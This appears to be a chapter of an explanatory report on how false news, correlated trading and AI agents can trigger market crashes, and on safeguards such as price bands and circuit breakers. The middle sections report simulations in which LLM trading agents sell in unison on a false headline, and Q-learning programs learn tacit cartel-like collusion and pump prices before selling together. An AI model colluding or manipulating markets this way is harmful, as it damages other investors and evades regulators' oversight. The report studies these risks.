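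In September 2008, a true but six-year-old story did similar damage. The Chicago Tribune had reported the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company in December 2002. The article reappeared in a list of popular stories on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, another newspaper, and a Google program indexed it as new. Google explained in a statement quoted by Out-Law News that the page carried the date 7 September 2008. The next day, according to The Register (2008), someone at a Florida research firm typed "bankruptcy 2008" into Google News and found the article.

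Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, pieced together what happened next. The times are approximate.

| 8 September 2008 | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | The research firm sends a summary to a Bloomberg service | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price starts to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
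| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | about $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | about $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

The price hit its low before the Bloomberg News headline appeared, so the first sellers must have learned of the story some other way, perhaps from the summary. The price had regained more than half of its loss before Bloomberg reported the denial. Some buyers may have noticed that the story was old. The article gave United's share price as 97 cents, when the shares had been trading at around $12.

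Google's indexing is the only step we can be sure was automatic. Nobody has publicly identified the sellers. Carvalho and colleagues cite a study by Lei and Li, which found that trades became more frequent but no larger and took place on more markets. Fast programs trade like this, but people using ordinary trading software could have done so too.

United's shares didn't fully recover right after the denial. Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the shares would have been worth without the false news, based on their usual relationship with the share market, other airline shares and the oil price. The shares were still unusually low after three trading days and reached the estimated price only on the seventh. Lehman Brothers failed a week after the false story, but adjusting for the health of US banks barely changed the result. Shares in four other large US airlines also fell on the morning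 of the false story, by 26% to 32% at their lowest, though the story was about United.

### The hacked message of April 2013

On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a large news agency, and at 1:07:50 p.m. posted a false headline about explosions in the White House. The Dow quickly fell by about 145 points, or 1%. At the CFTC's *Technology Advisory Committee Meeting* (2013) a week later, Bryan Durkin of CME Group said that S&P 500 futures had dropped from 1573 to 1557 and returned to 1573 within five minutes. Reuters estimated that the fall had briefly wiped $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500, according to KQED.

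Eric Hunsader, who ran Nanex, told Gandel that people had probably traded on the false message before programs did. The first high-frequency traders reacted about 15 seconds after the message, while most programs respond within milliseconds. Hunsader thought that programs following the market then joined in. People often cite this as the case in which machines read false news and crashed the market. Rogow wrote that a program searching for words like "explosion" and "White House" had started the selling, but also that regulators hadn't identified the firm responsible.

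Experts at the CFTC meeting also doubted that programs had traded on the message itself. Larry Tabb said that programs did trade on keywords in the news feeds that firms paid for, but few used Twitter yet, because it was hard to know who was writing and whether they knew anything. Keith Fishe pointed to the same delay as Hunsader. He added that even the paid feeds mostly gave trading programs economic figures, because a misplaced comma could change a sentence's meaning and lead to an expensive mistake.

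Fifteen seconds is enough time for a person to read one sentence and sell, but the delay doesn't rule out a news-reading program, which might be designed to wait for other accounts to repeat the message. Trading records could help settle the question, and the CFTC was examining five minutes of trading in 28 futures contracts, according to The Hill's *Markets watchdog*. But records of orders don't show why a program sent them. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, an academic study of the episode, notes that firms keep their algorithms secret, which makes it difficult to establish cause and effect.

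We know more about the programs that didn't sell. Some traders told Rogow that their systems checked the message against dozens of other signals, including whether other verified sources repeated it and where related tweets came from. When nothing confirmed the report, automatic kill switches kept these traders out of the market.

The quick recovery didn't help everyone. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton pointed out at the meeting that investors with stop orders might have sold near the bottom and not bought back in. In his statement that day, *Meltdown Moments* (Chilton, 2013), he said high-frequency traders had probably made money both on the way down and on the way up, though he cited no trading records.

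John Lothian, a member of the committee, thought that the people who had sold would learn to look for confirmation next time. Some probably did, but waiting also has a cost. Suppose that selling at once saves a firm 3% when a report is true and costs it 1% when it is false. If p is the chance that the report is true, selling at once pays on average when

3p > 1 − p

which means whenever p is above 25%. A firm can therefore do well by selling on reports that are probably false, and one loss on a hoax doesn't change that.

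Another member, Evelyn Fuhrer, thought the market had been lucky that only one source carried the false report, because traders could see that nobody else confirmed it. She expected a much worse result if hackers put the same story out through several news organisations at once.

### A fake picture and a tariff rumour

In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with an AI image generator, spread on Twitter. US share prices dipped by a few tenths of a percent and soon recovered after officials denied there had been an explosion. Trading programs may have sold because of the picture, but this is an assumption. A program that scored words could have reacted only to the captions, since it couldn't read the picture.

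On 7 April 2025 several news outlets carried a false report, and no hacker was involved. President Trump had imposed large tariffs on many countries the week before, and most US shares were 2% to 4% lower that morning, according to Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025). At around 8:30 a.m. an interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, one of Trump's economic advisers, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause in the tariffs. Hassett replied that the president would decide.

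NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) traced what happened to this answer on X, formerly Twitter. At about 10:11, an account with just over 1,100 followers posted that Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. About two minutes later, an account with more than 850,000 followers repeated the claim. The second account was called "Walter Bloomberg", which made it look like part of Bloomberg News, but it had no such affiliation.

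The television channel CNBC mentioned the claim at about 10:14. According to a news report that Axios linked to, CNBC was trying to explain why the market was rising, and one presenter noted that the source was unclear. The rumour itself had caused the rise. CNBC then put the claim in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published a story that cited CNBC.

This weakens the defence that had worked in 2013. A person or program looking for confirmation would have found dozens of accounts, a television channel and a news agency, but none had independent evidence. The price also seemed to confirm the report. Counting sources helps only if somebody checks where each one got the story.

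The S&P 500 rose by over 7% and then lost nearly all of that gain (Roberts, 2025, *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*). According to PolitiFact, CNBC reported the White House's denial at 10:33, about 22 minutes after the first known post. The index ended the day down 0.2%.

According to NPR, the value of US shares swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18. The first known post came three minutes into that period, so either something else caused part of the movement or the rumour was already circulating. Whoever ran the first account claimed the information came from "trading desks", which would fit an earlier source, but nobody has confirmed this.

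The evidence about programs is weak here too. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* cites the Wall Street Journal for the claim that the headlines triggered high-frequency trading. The report that Axios linked to mentions that many investors use software to search text for trading signals. Both claims are plausible, but neither is backed by trading records. People certainly reacted, since traders on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange were cheering by about 10:12.

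### Words as an input to trading

The evidence that trading programs read text is much stronger than the evidence that they caused any of these price moves. By 2009 a company called Streambase was letting high-speed trading firms use tweets in their programs, according to Gandel. In 2012 a Harvard professor estimated that nearly a third of high-frequency firms were considering whether to add sources such as news articles to their market data. Firms may have been interested because negative words in articles about a company predicted lower earnings and its share price took a day to respond, according to research cited by Carvalho and colleagues.

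Automated trading has therefore taken in human language for well over a decade, so programs that deal with numbers and programs that deal with people are less distinct than they seem. However, the programs of 2013 only turned a sentence into a score and the score into an order, without answering the person who wrote it.

False news also moved markets long before computers could read it. Michael Gorham, who had spent 18 years at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, told the CFTC meeting that false rumours of the president's assassination used to go round a couple of times a year. Chris Hehmeyer, another member of the committee, said the change was in how fast machines could react and information could spread. But a very fast fall doesn't prove that machines were selling. Emulex lost about half its value in 16 minutes in 2000, when people were probably doing most of the selling.

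## Many traders acting alike: from the quantitative funds of 2007 to AI agents

A false report can make thousands of traders sell at once, but traders can also act alike without any report if they own the same shares and follow similar rules. In August 2007, some of the most successful computer-driven hedge funds lost between 5% and 30% of their value this way, mostly while the wider share market was fairly calm.

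### The funds that lost together in August 2007

Most of these funds were market-neutral. They bought shares that their models rated as cheap and sold short an equal value of shares rated as expensive. For example, a fund with $100 million of its own money might borrow enough to hold $400 million of cheap shares against $400 million of short positions. If the whole market falls by 3%, the fund loses $12 million on the shares it owns and makes $12 million on those it sold short.

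Suppose a second fund with the same positions has to close them quickly. It sells the cheap shares, which pushes their prices down, and buys back the expensive ones, which pushes their prices up. If prices in each group move by 1%, the first fund loses $4 million on each side, a total of 8% of its own money. The market as a whole hardly moves, because the sales and purchases roughly cancel.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that a large fund or a bank's trading desk had sold off such a portfolio quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on risky US mortgages. In their account, its trades caused losses at other funds with similar positions, and when those funds cut their own positions to reduce risk, they made the losses worse.

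Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' internal data, so they tested the idea with a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day, it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better. These are its returns without borrowed money, next to those of the S&P 500.

| August 2007 | Test strategy | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | +0.62% |
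| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | +1.44% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −2.95% |
| Friday 10 | +5.92% | +0.04% |

The loss over the first three days was 7.6 times the strategy's typical three-day variation in 2006. The strategy then rebounded, and by Friday evening it was down only 0.43% for the week. This rebound is the best evidence for a forced sale, because prices would probably not have returned if the losses had come from bad news about the companies. Many funds had cut their positions by Friday, so they missed part of the recovery.

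As traders put more money into exploiting the same small price gaps, the strategy's average daily return before trading costs fell from 0.44% in 2000 to 0.13% in 2007. To earn its 2000 return in 2007, a fund would have needed positions more than three times as large for each dollar of its own money. The same test strategy had shown no sign of stress in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered disastrous losses. Similar strategies therefore don't always fail together, but they become more dangerous as traders put more borrowed money into them.

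In a second paper, also called *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) used records of individual trades to examine the timing more closely. Their simulations pointed to a brief sell-off on the morning of 1 August and a longer one from the market's opening on Monday 6 August until about 1 p.m. They also concluded that market makers temporarily withdrew money starting on 8 August, which would have left fewer traders to absorb the sales.

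Khandani and Lo called their original explanation tentative, and they had no records from the funds. If they are right, the danger came from how many funds held the same shares, which no fund could see in its own data. The funds' models may not have been wrong about the shares.

### How much a crowd of similar forecasters knows

The damage from shared mistakes depends on how strongly the mistakes are correlated. The correlation, r, is 0 when one forecaster's errors reveal nothing about another's, and 1 when they always go together. Suppose N forecasters make errors of the same typical size, with variance v, and we average their forecasts. The variance of the average's error is

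v × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

For independent forecasters this is v / N. The correlated group is therefore as good as a smaller group of independent forecasters, whose number is

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

If r is 0.68, ten forecasters are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 / r, which is less than 1.5 here.

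A correlation that high is realistic for copies of one language model. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of a small Meta model bet on the answers to quiz questions in a simulated market. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Across four families of models, the average correlation between copies was 0.68. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy was right 70.2% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. Markets of up to 40 copies did no better.

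Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference training, in which developers train a model to favour the answers that raters prefer. After this step, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The larger model's accuracy also rose from 68% to 78%, so a developer would have good reason to keep the step even though it makes the copies more alike.

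These were two-choice questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, so real forecasts may give different figures. Many people also get the same hard questions wrong, so a human crowd's correlation wouldn't be zero.

Using models from different companies helps only to a limited extent. In the same study, errors from different model families had a correlation of 0.40, so ten forecasters are worth about 2.2 independent ones. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports higher correlations, from 0.53 to 0.69, between models from three makers, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports 0.77 between different models' forecasting errors. At 0.77, three models give the equivalent of about 1.2 independent opinions.

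In a market, correlation also determines how large the worst burst of selling can be. Suppose 400 agents own 300 shares each, and each has a 10% chance of selling everything in the next few minutes. If they decide independently, they sell about 12,000 shares in total and almost never more than 18,000. If they all make the same decision, they usually sell nothing, but one time in ten they sell 120,000. The average is the same in both cases, so a market maker who looked only at average sales would be badly unprepared for a sale of 120,000 shares.

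### Four hundred agents in a simulated market

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions, such as placing orders. Wang and Saxena wanted to find out what many such agents might do to a market. They first asked three models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google what they would do with a holding of 300 shares. The cases differed in the recent price change and in whether the holding had already lost money, and half included an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company.

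The models from DeepSeek and Google sold every time they were given the headline, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of their shares. The models differed much more when they were given only prices. Luna never traded on a price change alone. DeepSeek's model sold 89% of the time after a 6% fall if its holding was already losing money. Google's model often bought after a fall, though it sometimes sold if its holding was already losing money.

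The researchers then built a simulated market with one share, whose true value is always $100. Each simulated agent owns 300 shares, makes a decision every four minutes and sells or buys as often as the real model did in a similar situation. On the other side are value traders, who buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. The price tends to settle where they buy as fast as everyone else sells:

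price fall in dollars = shares sold per second / 80

A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, so the price should fall by about $2.50. In the simulation, it fell by 2.6%. If 400 agents that together own 120,000 shares all sell within one four-minute cycle, they sell 500 a second, and the price should fall by about $6.25. The simulated fall was larger, probably because each agent sold its shares in a single order and each sale moved the price more once prices had begun to swing.

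The table gives the average deepest fall in three situations, with no agents and with 400 agents that all use the same model.

| Shock | No agents | Luna | DeepSeek | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline | 0.1% | 9.6% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Sale of 120,000 shares in ten minutes | 2.6% | 2.6% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| Sale of 220,000 shares in five minutes | 9.2% | 9.2% | 17.3% | 10.8% |

Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% as a flash crash. The headline caused one in every run with 400 agents, whichever model they used. With DeepSeek agents, it caused one in 92% of runs with 200 agents but only 2% with 100. They chose the 220,000-share sale to match the depth of the May 2010 crash, and DeepSeek agents made the fall nearly twice as deep. Luna agents did not affect the depth because they ignored prices.

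The agents also sold too much when the bad news was true. If the share's real value fell by 8%, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below its new value.

Mixing the three models helped only where they reacted differently. With 400 agents, the headline still crashed the market every time, because all three models reacted to it in much the same way. In the test with the outside sale, however, the 2010-sized crash deepened only to 12.8%, because a third of the agents now ignored prices.

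The agents acted slowly. Wang and Saxena chose the four-minute cycle because TradingAgents, an open-source design, took more than 240 seconds to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration. The high-frequency traders who cancel orders within 500 microseconds could act almost half a million times in that period. The crashes depended on hundreds of agents reaching the same decision within the same few minutes. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs, though 600 still did so in 97%.

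Greater speed made matters worse, however. When DeepSeek's agents decided every minute, they deepened the 2010-sized crash to 35.9%.

Two simple rules outside the language model prevented the damage. One froze the agents' orders after a sharp fall in price, and the other stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3%. With both in place, the headline lowered the price by only 1.1%, and the agents no longer deepened the other two falls. But when the researchers replaced the loss limit with a stop order, which sold at the same 3% loss instead of halting trading, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, because each sale pushed other agents past their limits.

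The trading pause that US exchanges apply to large stocks never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. It compares the price with its average over the previous five minutes, and because the agents sold over four minutes, the average fell along with the price.

The percentages aren't forecasts for a real market, because all the agents own the same share, nearly all of them see the headline, and each sells its whole position at once. The market is also thin enough that a sale of about $12 million lowers the price by 2.6%. The number of agents needed for a crash grew roughly in proportion to the market's depth, so a market ten times deeper required about 3,000. When agents split each sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 did.

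The simulation is calmer than a real market in one respect, because its value traders always know the true price and never stop buying. In the crashes of 2010 and 2016, many buyers left because they didn't trust the prices they saw.

The simulated agents mostly followed a table of the models' earlier answers, which could have missed how a model reacts to a fall that its own copies are causing. To check this, Wang and Saxena had Luna make each decision live in some runs. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine runs out of ten, as it did with the table.

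### Algorithms that learn to act together

The agents in that experiment acted alike because they used models that gave similar answers. Trading programs can also learn to act together while they compete. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and comes to prefer those that have paid best. A common version, Q-learning, keeps an estimate of what each action is worth in each situation and updates it after every attempt:

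new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × latest result

The latest result includes what the program expects to earn later, and a is the weight it gives to new experience.

*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes experiments by Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji. They put several Q-learning programs in a simulated market as speculators with private information about an asset's value. The programs couldn't communicate, but they often ended up trading less aggressively than competing traders would, much as members of a cartel do.

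An example shows why a cartel would do this. Suppose two speculators know that a share trading at $100 is worth $110, every 1,000 shares they buy raise the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| What the two speculators do | Shares each buys | Final price | Profit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete | 3,333 | $106.67 | about $11,100 |
| Hold back together | 2,500 | $105.00 | $12,500 |

If one trader holds back and the other buys 3,750 shares, the buyer makes about $14,100 and the one who held back makes about $9,400. So each has an incentive to break the arrangement, and economists have generally thought that people need to talk to each other to sustain one.

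The programs did this in two ways. When there was little random trading by others, they learned that if one of them traded too much, the price would cross a threshold and the rest would trade aggressively for a while, which cost everyone money. When there was a lot of random trading, an aggressive trade sometimes lost money through bad luck, and the programs stopped making aggressive trades before they could learn that they were usually profitable. Goldstein calls this "artificial stupidity". Neither pattern appeared at medium levels of random trading.

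Collusion like this makes a market less liquid and its prices less informative, though it doesn't crash the market. In the example, the price reflects half of the speculators' good news when they hold back, compared with two-thirds when they compete. Such collusion would also be hard to police, because regulators have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent, and it involves neither.

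A later paper by the same three researchers deals with programs that can plan ahead. Goldstein reports that these programs learned to push the price well above the asset's true value, drawing in investors who buy whatever is rising, and then to sell before the price fell back. In his slides, he describes the end as a crash-like reversal, because the programs sell together. The simulated market also includes arbitrageurs, but their trading is limited, according to Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*. Without those limits, they could sell as the price rose and probably stop the rise early.

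Goldstein argues that results from these experiments should apply to real markets because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, doesn't know that it is in a laboratory. But the simulated market could still be a poor copy of a real one, in which rivals come and go and change their methods. He also says there are no data on which traders use which algorithms, so the results are hard to check against actual trading.

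### When investors must guess what others will do

In *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank in May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had AI investors in a mutual fund each decide whether to take their money out early or stay. The paper doesn't represent the bank's official view.

Suppose ten investors have $100 each in a fund whose assets will gain 10% if it can hold them. If everyone stays, each gets $110. If the fund has to sell early, it receives only 80 cents on the dollar. When five investors leave with $100 each, it must sell $625 of assets to pay them. The remaining $375 grows to about $412, or $82.50 for each of the five who stayed. An investor is therefore better off staying if they expect the others to stay, but leaving if they expect half of them to leave.

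The researchers compared Q-learning programs with language models. Both left the fund when its investments were clearly weak and stayed when they were clearly strong. In between, where the best choice depended on what the others would do, the Q-learning programs settled on a common rule and left or stayed together. The language models made different predictions about one another, so some left and others stayed, despite identical instructions.

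When there was a risk of default, the Q-learning programs left too often, even when staying was better on average. A program that suffered a rare default lowered its estimate of staying and then seldom tried it again, so it didn't learn how rare defaults were. This resembles the artificial stupidity in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's work, except that here it produced unnecessary withdrawals. The language models calculated the average return and were largely unaffected.

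This differs from Wang and Saxena's results, in which language models sold almost in unison. The results probably differ because a headline about an investigation is a clear reason to sell, while the models in the fund experiment had no information about what the others would do. When Anand and colleagues gave each model slightly different private information about the fund's investments, the models formed more similar expectations and acted more consistently. Agents using the same model therefore don't always act alike, and shared news may matter more than shared software.

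### Whether more varied models would help

Several officials and economists worry about a monoculture, in which many traders rely on the same model, data or strategy and so make the same errors at the same time. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that the financial incentive to use alternative models could disappear, according to CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*. A firm that chooses a slightly less accurate model bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit of a more varied market goes to others. Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, cited by Anand and colleagues, argue that AI's speed and reliance on common data could make markets shift from calm to crisis more suddenly.

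AI could instead make markets more varied. If trading programs become cheap to build, more people can try unusual strategies and give their programs different instructions and private data. In the CNA article, a researcher who studies rivers and glaciers and had never traded anything describes building a working platform in six days with an AI coding tool. The researcher found this alarming, because thousands of people might do the same with the same few language models.

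Some experimental evidence supports the hopeful view. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as a sceptic or an expert in the subject, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no measurable loss of accuracy. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) examined 113 questions from a forecasting tournament and found that the strongest groups combined accurate models that made different errors. A firm that wants good forecasts therefore has its own reason to use several models, which partly answers Hall's worry about incentives.

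But giving agents different instructions didn't reliably prevent a crash in Wang and Saxena's simulation. They told some agents to act as cautious retirees, others as day traders, and so on. With 200 DeepSeek agents, the headline crashed the market in 4% of runs instead of 93%. With 400, the market still crashed every time because enough agents sold anyway. Some roles also made the 2010-sized crash deeper. Luna's agents had ignored prices before, but those told to follow trends sold as prices fell.

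Traders can also use different models and still own the same things. According to Khandani and Lo, the funds of 2007 lost most when their holdings overlapped most, and a fund that had built its own model could still end up with the same shares as its rivals. Similarly, two agents with nothing else in common will sell together if both have a stop order at a 3% loss. More varied models would help most when the shared mistake is in how the models interpret news, and least when it is in the portfolio or the selling rule.

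People also act alike. Mutual funds sold heavily in October 1987 without a common model, and so did investors in countries with little portfolio insurance. Experiments should therefore compare AI agents with the people or older programs they would replace, not only with each other.

### How far traders use AI agents now

In April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that the financial system wasn't yet using generative AI or AI agents in a way that posed a systemic risk. CNA quotes the committee's warning that the risks were "likely to increase, potentially rapidly". Wang and Saxena write that by the middle of the year the Bank was warning publicly that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown.

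Small investors are already using AI trading agents. Robinhood, an American broker, reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026. That June, Democrats on a US House committee sent the head of the SEC 13 questions about AI trading agents, including whether they might make correlated decisions.

AI agents seem to be more common in prediction markets. CNA cites an estimate that they operate more than 30% of the wallets on Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. This is weak evidence about the stock market, and those wallets may not account for a large share of the money on Polymarket.

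Published research designs are a poor guide to how much agents trade. Wang and Saxena examined the code of seven designs and found that none could place an order with a broker. The designs produced decisions or tested strategies on past prices, and someone would have to connect them to a trading account before they could trade.

A group of 1,500 agents, equal to about 1% of the accounts that Robinhood reported, was enough to crash a market five times deeper than the one in Wang and Saxena's main experiment. But all 1,500 would have to own the same share and use a model that reacts to the news in the same way. The number of accounts doesn't show how many agents meet either condition, or how much money they control.

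## Halts, limits and kill switches

In the simulated market of 400 AI agents, two simple rules outside the language model prevented the crashes. Real markets have similar rules. Some act inside the trading firm, others act at the exchange, and a few apply only after a trade.

### Checks inside the firm

A bad order is easiest to stop before it reaches an exchange. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, covers brokers that send orders to an exchange or let customers do so. Their systems must block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look mistaken because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. The rule ended "naked access", in which a customer's program sent orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks by the broker.

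The SEC let each broker set its own limits. Knight Capital built up about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that pace, a hard limit of $50 million would have stopped its router after about 20 seconds, and a 7% loss on those positions would have cost $3.5 million instead of over $460 million. The rule had been in force for about a year when the router failed, so it helped only firms that had set sensible limits and connected them to the right systems.

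Since January 2018, European Union rules have required firms that use trading algorithms to limit the price, value and size of each order and the number of messages they send. Their monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and they must have a kill switch that can cancel all of a firm's unfilled orders at once. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU. However, Citigroup's mistake showed that limits on each order do little when one basket contains hundreds of orders.

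A kill switch also doesn't undo the trades a firm has already made. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have had well over $1 billion of unwanted positions to close.

### Price bands for a single share

The exchange can also stop a share from trading too far from its recent price. The US system, called Limit Up-Limit Down, sets a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% on each side, or wider near the end of the day.

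The example share has an average price of $10.00, so nobody can trade it below $9.50 or above $10.50. The example order book held bids for 2,600 shares, the lowest at $9.90. If someone sends a market order to sell 3,000 shares, and the only other bid is a placeholder at one cent, the last 400 shares would sell for $4 in total without a band. With the band, the exchange can offer them at $9.50 instead, which starts a 15-second countdown. Trading continues if buyers take all 400 shares in that time. Otherwise, every US exchange stops trading the share for five minutes, and the exchange that lists it then holds an auction to restart trading.

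The band moves with the average, as it did in the simulation with AI agents, so it stops sudden falls better than steady ones. If the share fell by 1% a minute with trades spread evenly, its five-minute average would be only about 2.5% above the latest price, so the share could lose 18% in 20 minutes without a pause. Only a steady fall of about 2% a minute or more would reach the limit.

The bands also depend on software that can fail. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the system that published them let Berkshire Hathaway Class A shares, worth more than $600,000 each, trade at $185.10. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled those trades.

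### Halts for the whole market

A circuit breaker is an exchange rule that halts or limits trading after a set price move. The US market-wide version measures how far the S&P 500 has fallen from its previous close. According to IT Brew, a technology news site, a fall of 7% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. After 3:25 p.m. only the 20% level applies.

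The first rule for market-wide trading halts came after the 1987 crash, and by 2010 a halt required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell by about 9%, which was too little to trigger one. The only pause that might have helped that day was the one in the futures market.

A pause can help by lowering the feedback gain. In the earlier example, the gain was 0.6 in a normal market and 0.9 after market makers had cancelled a third of their bids. Further bad news that would lower prices by 1% on its own lowers them by 2.5% at the first gain and by 10% at the second. A pause gives market makers time to check their data, find out what they own and post those bids again. It also gives investors who would buy at the lower price time to notice it. The SEC's staff made a similar argument after the 2010 crash, and added that a pause lets traders reset their algorithms.

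A pause in trading doesn't remove pending sell orders. Stop orders are still in place when trading resumes, and some programs may have fallen behind schedule and have more to sell. The weekend before the crash of 19 October 1987 was in effect a long pause, and portfolio insurers still had a backlog of sales on Monday.

Jay Woods, a former floor governor of the New York Stock Exchange, told IT Brew that a one-day fall of 22% can't happen again because trading stops at 20%. The halt does limit the recorded fall for that day, but someone who wanted to sell after a 20% fall will still want to sell the next morning, and may then accept an even lower price.

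### Cancelling trades afterwards

When the other safeguards fail, exchanges can cancel trades made at clearly wrong prices. In May 2010 they did not decide how far off a price had to be until after the crash, and firms had stopped buying partly because they did not know which trades would be cancelled.

Later that year the SEC approved fixed thresholds for canceling mistaken trades. If a mistake affected only a few stocks, an exchange could cancel trades at least 10% away from the proper price for stocks priced at up to $25, and at least 3% away for those above $50. If it affected more than 20 stocks, the threshold was 30%. Knight's orders in 2012 affected about 150 stocks, but prices moved far enough for exchanges to cancel trades in only six of them, and Knight had to bear almost all of its loss.

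A higher threshold for cancelling trades makes buyers in a crash more certain that their trades will stand, but it leaves more people with losses from somebody else's mistake. Price bands make the choice of threshold easier because they prevent most trades at extreme prices. Since 2022, US exchanges have mostly let trades made inside the bands stand.

### Too many pauses at once

The price bands worsened the disruption in US markets on the morning of 24 August 2015. Chinese shares had fallen by more than 8% overnight, and US shares opened sharply lower. The SEC's staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses that day in 471 shares and exchange-traded products, many of them in ETFs. A large fund that followed the S&P 500 briefly traded about 26% below its previous close, although the index was never down much more than 5%.

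Arbitrageurs couldn't buy the cheap fund and sell the shares it contained, because trading in many of those shares had paused or hadn't opened yet. Trading in the fund then paused too, and without its price, other funds were harder to value.

The pauses also slowed the recovery, because the bands limit rises as well as falls. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $100 a share but trading restarts at $75, with a band of 10%. The price can rise to $82.50 before the next pause. If trading restarts at that price, the next limit is $90.75, and the one after that is $99.83. The fund could go through three more pauses before getting back to about $100, even if everyone agreed that it was worth that much.

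Exchanges have since changed how trading in a paused share restarts. The share now stays paused until its main exchange can hold an auction, and the range of prices allowed in that auction widens step by step if buyers and sellers don't match. This makes a restart at a bad price less likely, though some pauses last longer.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. Both happened on the first day. On 7 January the index fell 5% within about 15 minutes of the opening. After trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in about two minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

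The regulator blamed the magnet effect, the tendency of traders to sell sooner when a halt is near. Suppose an investor intends to sell this afternoon. Selling immediately would cost 1% in worse prices, and being unable to sell until tomorrow would cost 5% on average. If p is the chance that the market closes first, it is better to sell now when

p × 5% > 1%

which means whenever p is above 20%. Each sale brings the price nearer the limit and raises p for everyone else. For a short pause, the cost of waiting might be only 1.25%, and then p would have to exceed 80%. The effect should therefore be strongest when a halt lasts a long time and when the price is already close to the limit. China's second level closed the market for the day and was only two percentage points below the first.

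The timing on 7 January fits this explanation well, but investors had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was falling, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to end. Share prices in Shanghai also fell sharply after the rule was suspended, by more than 5% on 11 January and more than 6% on 26 January. The circuit breaker probably sped up the first week's falls, but it doesn't seem to have been the main reason people wanted to sell.

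Studies of the effect have had mixed results. David Cho and colleagues found in 2003 that share prices in Taiwan rose faster as they neared the daily upper limit, but found only weak evidence of a similar effect near the lower limit. David Abad and Roberto Pascual found in 2007 that traders in Spain didn't place their orders early. A Spanish share that reached its limit went into a short auction, so the difference may come from how long traders expected to wait, as in the example.

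On 27 October 1997, the United States had an experience a little like China's. Trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow fell 350 points, and the Dow reached the next limit, a 550-point fall, about 25 minutes after trading resumed. The limits were fixed in points, and the Dow had risen so much since they were set that a 350-point fall was only 4.5%. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year.

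### The American halts of March 2020

The 7% halt came into use four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of the halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

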